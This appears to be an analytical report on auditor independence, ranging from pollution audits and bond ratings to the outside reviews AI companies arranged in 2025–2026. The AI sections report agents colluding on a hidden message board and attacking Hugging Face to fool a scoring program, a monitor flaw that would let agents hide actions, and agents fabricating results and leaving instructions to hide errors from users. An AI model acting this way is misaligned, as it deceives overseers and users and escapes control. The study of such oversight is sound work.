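Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports in both groups with the engineers' readings. In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The fraud was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. An auditor inventing a reading has a reason to choose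 one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

Under the changed system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors apparently still invented some readings, since they reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

The researchers could test whether the new system had attracted more honest firms, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. When they compared each firm with itself over the two years, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, which changed who chose the auditor, who paid it and whether anyone would check its work.

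About six months after the last audits, plants in the changed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the average reduction comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to about 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

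The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, because accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

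The regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study. 3ie doesn't list a common pool of money among the changes. India has since extended random assignment to the whole country through rules issued in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns, however, that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

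### Four changes at once

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that Duflo co-founded, attributes the improvement to removing the auditors' conflict of interest and says it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets. The paper itself, however, warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors, and it doesn't claim to identify which of the four changes caused the improvement. The researchers introduced them together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately.

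There is, however, some indirect evidence. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the changed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. But the bonus began for every auditor in that system at once, so anything else that changed for them at the start of the second year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that rechecks mattered on their own, because auditors at plants in the ordinary system reported more accurately if the engineers had recently rechecked another of their clients.

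The higher fee probably achieved little by itself. Firms that worked under both systems received the extra income but still reported less truthfully on the plants that had hired them. An auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the client, without taking any measurements.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors face rechecks but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still wins business. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody rechecks their work, a plant can bribe whichever auditor it gets. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to invent the results. That reasoning is persuasive, but it means the experiment can't show what would happen if a regulator changed only who pays the auditors.

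### Bond ratings and the issuer's fee

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In the early 1970s, the large American agencies changed only who paid for the ratings, from the investors who used them to the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and its rival S&P in July 1974, so for four years the same bond could have one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors.

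*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It lowered the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year on average at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

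The pattern fits a conflict of interest well, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became more accurate and timelier at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors still paid. It attributes the improvement to private information that agencies get through their contracts with issuers.

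Both findings may be true, since an agency can learn more from a paying client and also flatter it. In DeAngelo's terms, the client's payment may make an auditor more likely to discover a problem and less likely to report it. The two studies differ mainly in which effect was larger.

Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) reports that Egan-Jones, an American rating agency paid by investors, gives more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields. The effect is stronger for the kinds of bond that insurance companies usually buy. Insurers must hold capital against risky bonds, and regulators accept Egan-Jones's ratings when calculating how much, so insurers benefit from high-yield bonds with favourable ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog,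 2018) also presents preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though scrutiny from a company's own investors can counteract this.

More recent comparisons don't favour either model. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. The gap between S&P and Fitch suggests that an agency's own standards matter at least as much as who pays it.

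A fund financed by consumer groups might similarly reward an auditor of AI assistants for finding scandals. A government that pays for audits might prefer an auditor who is lenient with its own country's companies. Who pays affects the direction in which an auditor is tempted to err, so whoever designs the system has to ask which findings each possible payer would prefer.

### Factory inspections and returning auditors

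Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

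Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so the difference doesn't come from better factories paying for their own audits. The brand usually decided who paid, and according to the researchers' interviews, that decision didn't depend on how many violations a factory had. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and the study had no independent check on how many violations the auditors missed.

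The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, though the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the auditing firm still had to please the brand as its customer, even when the factory paid. In Gujarat the plant chose and paid the auditor and could replace it, and the regulator barely read the reports. Having the audited company pay seems to do less damage when that company doesn't also control who gets the next contract.

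Short and colleagues also found that auditing teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included somebody who had inspected that factory before. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they already know, or grow friendly with the managers. The researchers therefore recommend that brands require auditing firms to rotate their staff.

The benefit of rotating auditors has to be weighed against the loss of experience. Teams reported more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing firm, though each extra year added less than the one before. The published estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member has five years' experience reports roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member has one year. Rotation helps if the newcomer is as skilled as the person who leaves, but a firm that replaces a veteran with a beginner would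 probably lose more than it gained. Managers at several auditing firms also pointed out that a returning auditor works faster, which makes the audit cheaper.

These results concern individual inspectors, whom the firm reassigned for its own convenience. A law that forces a company to change its audit firm is harsher, because the whole firm's knowledge of the client is lost. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, where an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's books, a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year. Rotation alone can also achieve little. In Gujarat, a three-year limit was in force throughout, but a plant that had to change firms could hire another one willing to sell it a passing report.

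### People who believe their own biased judgement

Laboratory experiments suggest that many biased judgements are sincere, unlike an invented pollution reading, which the auditor knows is false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied people with ties to one side of a dispute. These ties influenced participants' public statements and private judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If participants had only been saying what their side wanted, their private judgements should have moved back towards the truth. Their private judgements were instead consistent with their public statements, so the researchers concluded that participants believed their biased assessments.

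Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest gradually compromise people in a profession, who remain unaware of how far they have gone. The theory would explain how Andersen's people could have come to trust structures they had helped to design.

Unlike in the experiments, bonuses for accuracy apparently did improve the reports in Gujarat. This is probably because the auditors there could report accurately whenever they chose to, by taking the sample and writing down the figure. Money can persuade people to stop lying, but it is less useful when they already think their answer is right.

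The experiments have the usual weaknesses of laboratory studies. Participants judge an invented case for a short time and have no professional reputation to protect. Reputation might make real auditors more careful, but they also have larger fees at stake and much longer relationships with their clients.

Auditors of AI assistants can be biased in many ways without meaning to be. An auditor paid by the provider might look harder for software faults, like those in the repeat of the sponsored-flight experiment, after a bad result than after a good one. The auditor also has to decide which answers to discard as garbled, and whether a more convenient departure time excuses the €230 flight. Setting these rules before the test, and hiding from graders which company made the assistant, would help reduce bias regardless of who pays the auditor.

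### How far the findings apply to AI audits

The Gujarat system relied on a measurable right answer, which engineers could check by returning to the same chimney about ten days later with the same equipment. Some claims about an assistant's loyalty can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports how often an assistant steered users on 400 standard requests, a second auditor can run 400 more. If the true rate is 6%, two honest audits of this size would usually differ by no more than about 3.3 percentage points. A recheck could therefore expose an auditor who reported zero, but not one who lowered 6% to 4%. The second auditor would also need to test the same version of the assistant.

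The rechecks and the accuracy bonus would therefore work only for narrow claims, such as "the choice of flight does not change when only the commission changes". A second measurement cannot settle a general verdict that an assistant serves its users, because that verdict depends on how much worse a deal has to be before it counts as disloyal. Rewarding auditors for agreeing with a second opinion on such a verdict might even do harm, because they would learn to guess what other auditors think.

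Randomly assigning auditors worked in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of certified firms, but only a few companies train the leading AI models, and few organisations are qualified to examine them. If there were three auditors and six providers, each provider would soon meet the same auditors again, and could later reward a lenient one with a job or a consulting contract. The engineers who did the rechecks in Gujarat came from colleges that never audited these plants, and an AI scheme would need a similar second group of experts. Rotating auditors is also difficult when few are qualified, since the next auditor may be less skilled than the last.

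A small number of companies would also make the scheme hard to evaluate. If a regulator moved three of six providers, chosen at random, to assigned auditors, the clearest possible result would be that those three received the three harshest reports. Even that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the change had no effect. Duflo and colleagues note that concentration may help, because an auditor in a small market has more reputation to lose, but they say recent American experience shows that this is not enough without a regulator.

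There are enough deployers for random assignment, rechecks and a proper trial, since thousands of travel sites, shops and banks can build assistants on the same few models. More people also have the expertise to test whether a shop's assistant favours products with higher commissions than to search a model's weights for a planted loyalty. The Gujarat evidence applies best to audits of these finished products, which is also where commissions come in.

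Some findings apply even where the answer can't be measured and the market is small. In any industry, if an auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests in the report, somebody should ask whether the tests took place. The experiments on sincere bias probably apply more strongly to loyalty than to pollution, because a contested standard leaves more room for judgement. If nobody acts on an unfavourable audit, a provider has little reason to change its assistant, just as plants slightly over the legal limit had little reason to clean up.

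The strongest reason for caution about ending payment by the client is that auditors could lose access to what they need to examine. Gujarat's auditors could take a sample from a pipe, and the law required plants to submit to the audit. An AI auditor may need training data, ranking code and commission contracts, which a company shares more readily with a firm it has hired, as bond issuers apparently did with the rating agencies they paid. If AI auditors were paid from a common pool but had no legal right to this material, they could find very little, even if they were willing to report everything they found.

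## The outside reviews that AI companies arranged in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI companies let in several outside reviewers in 2025 and 2026, and gave some of them access to unreleased models and internal records, as well as desks in the office. There was no common scheme for assigning reviewers, so each company chose its own and set their terms. Those terms show how independent a reviewer can be when access depends on the company's goodwill.

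### METR's unpaid reviews

The companies turned most often to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model usage that the companies supply. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists eight evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between January 2025 and September 2026. METR produced another three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement.

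METR refuses fees, so it does not have the income that, in DeAngelo's argument, an auditor is afraid to lose. But if it offended a company, it could still lose access to that company's unreleased models, and with it the ability to do the work its donors pay for.

A company can also limit a review by choosing the question. In 2025, as OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, it trained copies to be dangerous to estimate what criminals could do with the model. It then invited METR and others to comment on the method, but would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. A travel site could limit a loyalty audit in the same way, so that the auditor suggests quick improvements to the site's own test for steering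 but never reports whether the assistant steers users.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the comments on gpt-oss led to changes, and the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI says that, under its usual terms, it offers every assessor payment or free model usage, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts.

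One excerpt from OpenAI's contracts defines confidential information to include whatever an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model, and another includes the contract's own terms. A third exempts non-commercial research on models that the public can already use. Under that exemption, an auditor could publish a finding that the live ChatGPT was steering customers, but would need OpenAI's written consent to publish the same finding about an unreleased version.

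### One report on four companies

In February and March 2026 METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

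The companies had no right to approve this report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also disclosed what it had conceded. Any company could leave silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. The companies could also redact anything non-public about themselves, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

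METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, as any careful editor might. Its choice to avoid inviting comparisons between companies is a bigger drawback, because someone choosing between two assistants mainly wants to know which company does better. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

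### Two investigations inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each of two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published by CNA, that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

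OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. In a similar three-week exercise, published in March 2026, METR had also found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

While the monitoring exercise was under way, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood for a second investigation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and its plans to fix the problems. The investigators took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free model access.

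They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

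OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days, but they returned twice to resolve open questions and spent six days there in total. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the New York Times that they did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day (the article appeared in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

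They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and had too little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI models do much of the reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found these models credulous and often persuaded by the rogue agents' reasoning.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the version METR wrote for OpenAI. After further comments from the company, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR admitted weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. But it stood by its "substantive claims and conclusions" and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to them.

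The published findings are embarrassing enough that OpenAI evidently did not use its comments to hide the main ones, but outsiders can't check for subtler effects without the earlier drafts. The limits on scope probably mattered more. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important than the part METR saw, both for judging the incident's severity and for checking whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two-month incident, but in less depth. Its spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support later investigations.

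### Anthropic hires a business partner

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company it already did business with.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the embedded evaluation. It will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as it should. Embedded evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions, talk to employees, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity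 for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It justified this by the urgency of the task and said that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

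- frontier AI companies do not own or govern it;
- it has no other significant commercial business with them;
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition, unless its other dealings with Anthropic are too small to count as significant. It also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when they trust products such as Anthropic's. DeAngelo's argument is somewhat reassuring, because a firm of Accenture's size could withstand losing one client. But Anthropic may matter a great deal to Faculty, as Enron did to Andersen's Houston office.

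Anthropic said it would announce evaluators besides Accenture and that Accenture would also work with other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. One candidate evaluator was METR, which would cover its own costs.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal ties. Its policy is to reduce other conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have published any findings from their partnership.

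### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November and tied them to commitments it had made in a White House accord in September. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will monitor and debug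 training with its tools for analysing a model's internal activity.

The table compares these engagements with the earlier ones. METR designed the four-company exercise, and the companies volunteered for it. In the other engagements, the AI company picked the reviewer or agreed to give it access. "Offered" refers to OpenAI's 2025 policy of offering compensation to every assessor, though the assessor may have declined it.

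| Review | Payment from the company | What the reviewer could see | Control over the published text | What the reviewer examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | None | OpenAI's test results and details of its method | OpenAI's usual terms required its approval | How OpenAI estimated the worst misuse |
| METR on four companies, February–March 2026 | None | Internal models, their reasoning, non-public information | Companies could redact their own information but not approve the report | Risk of rogue deployments |
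| METR and Redwood on monitoring, July–August 2026 | None to METR | Code, documents, some staff | Summary only, with redactions that the researchers could not disclose | Weaknesses in the monitoring of agents |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, July–August 2026 | No fee, about $400,000 in free usage | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, on site for six days | OpenAI could redact, and METR edited after its comments | The agents' behaviour before and during the attack |
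| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Anthropic pays | Promised access comparable to an employee's | No standard yet | Models, alignment, safeguards |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Offered | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Covert action against the developer |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | None | Model versions and records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Misaligned behaviour in that run |
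| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Offered | Selected models, alignment tests and results, some researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Offered | The models' internal activity | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Problems during training |

Goodfire's engagement looks least like an audit. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Under the accountants' standard for assurance work, this would count as consulting. thezvi thought it resembled contract work and noted a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

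Apollo's engagement is closer to an audit because Apollo will assess stated claims and publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. The four-month project had not begun when Apollo announced it, and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the start date was still unknown. None of the four engagements can have produced much by early December.

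### The dispute over access

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI staff's messages on Slack, and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company first.

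Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also noted that METR had proposed a much broader assessment in October, and that OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, as it had with the Hugging Face attack. None of the four engagements examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. He still welcomed the engagements as a first step by credible organisations.

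OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for issuing statements about what assessors learn informally.

That process matters because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had trained its model on text praising a partner airline. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to find the training files or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and any auditor should want corroboration anyway. But it works only if Apollo can get access to the files, and OpenAI may withhold information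 because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

The announcement followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing will succeed only if auditors get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly walking back Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements to their access in the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

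Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to speak to an assessor. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

The companies' main argument for limits is that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish article, cites a Reuters report of 13 October that both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to restrict what evaluators could do with the information they gathered. The risk is real, since Accenture and METR both expect to work with several competing developers. METR uses internal barriers to address it, and its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know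 about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems despite the owners' intellectual property, they can examine AI companies too.

Secrecy is a good reason for supervised devices and for redacting technical details, but a weaker one for leaving the company's repairs out of an investigation, because investigators could examine the repairs on the same devices under the same redaction rules.

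### Obeying the developer and serving the user

METR was founded around the danger that developers lose control of AI, and most of the other reviewers study closely related questions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects of its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In its new engagement, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which means covert action against the developer's intentions:

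1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

If a provider deliberately trained its model to prefer airlines that pay the provider, the model would be carrying out its developer's intentions when it booked the €230 flight. All four claims could be true and Apollo's assessment could be faultless, but the traveller would still overpay.

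A model that is loyal to users could also fail Apollo's test. If the developer wants its partners promoted and the model secretly books the cheapest flight, it serves the traveller by subverting the developer. Apollo would be right to report this, because a model that covertly overrides instructions for a good reason might also do so for a bad one. But a user who read only the verdict would not learn which flight the model tends to choose.

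Some behaviour harms both the developer and the user. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had left instructions telling later versions to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users, as The Geek also reported. These findings are the closest the engagements come to testing loyalty, but they don't show whether an assistant favours a paying partner, since no partner gained from the fabricated results.

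Whether these reviews cover a secret loyalty may depend on who planted it. If a hostile state or a rogue employee had planted it, the model would be working against its developer's intentions, and assessors with access to training data might find it. If the company's chief executive had ordered it, coverage would depend on whether the executive's wishes count as the developer's intentions. The assessors would then also be relying on conversations with staff the executive's company had approved.

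None of the published scopes includes a test of whether an assistant favours its provider, a sponsor or an advertiser over the user. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the November engagements as covering alignment, monitoring, training problems and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as evidence about critical capabilities and safety mitigations. Putting safety first is defensible, because 700 agents attacking another company can do more damage than a user overpaying for a ticket.

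Adding a loyalty test would require little more access. OpenAI's list of resources for assessors includes model versions, source code, training data and discussions with engineers. An assessor could use these to swap brand names in requests to an unreleased model, search the training data for advertisers' names, and ask engineers whether any advertising data reaches the model that writes the answers. Compared with outsiders using test accounts, the assessor could more directly test OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The assessor would also want records of advertising deals, which are not on the list.

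Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to user loyalty because it covers gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI had no release test for flattery before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and a reviewer with this assignment might have noticed that. Transluce could now check whether any of OpenAI's tests would detect favouritism towards OpenAI or its advertisers, if both organisations regard such favouritism as an alignment problem.

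## Laws and proposals on who appoints AI auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their reviewers voluntarily. A law that makes audits compulsory also has to specify who picks the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor must examine. Two compulsory schemes for software have run long enough to have a track record.

### Hiring software and large platforms

New York City began enforcing an audit rule for hiring software in July 2023. Before an employer uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Anyone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company, cannot be the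 auditor.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with an unfavourable result can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may be the favourable ones. A loyalty law that applied only to assistants that "substantially influence" purchases would let travel sites exempt themselves in the same way.

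The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

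Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Accounting and consulting firms did most of the work. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a pass. Critics objected that the companies had chosen and paid their auditors. They also noted that many of the Act's duties are vague, so companies and auditors had to work out their own benchmarks, which made the reports hard to compare. The audits cover some matters close to loyalty, such as whether a platform labels its ads, but not whether its recommendations serve the user.

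### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares the requirement with the European platform audits and sees a shift from disclosure to outside verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A travel site that builds its assistant on another company's model, for example, is exempt.

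The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase. Accenture, which does other business with Anthropic, could audit it if the phrase means only owning shares, but probably could not if it covers any substantial commercial relationship. The audit provisions don't ban consulting, limit how many years an auditor may stay, or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer.

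The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, a right no reviewer had under the voluntary arrangements of 2025 and 2026. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked under similar restrictions and ran short of time.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must describe their character and justify them. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to receive some, but nothing requires developers to send them.

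The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer therefore writes much of the standard the auditor applies. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but have mostly not been established for examining AI models.

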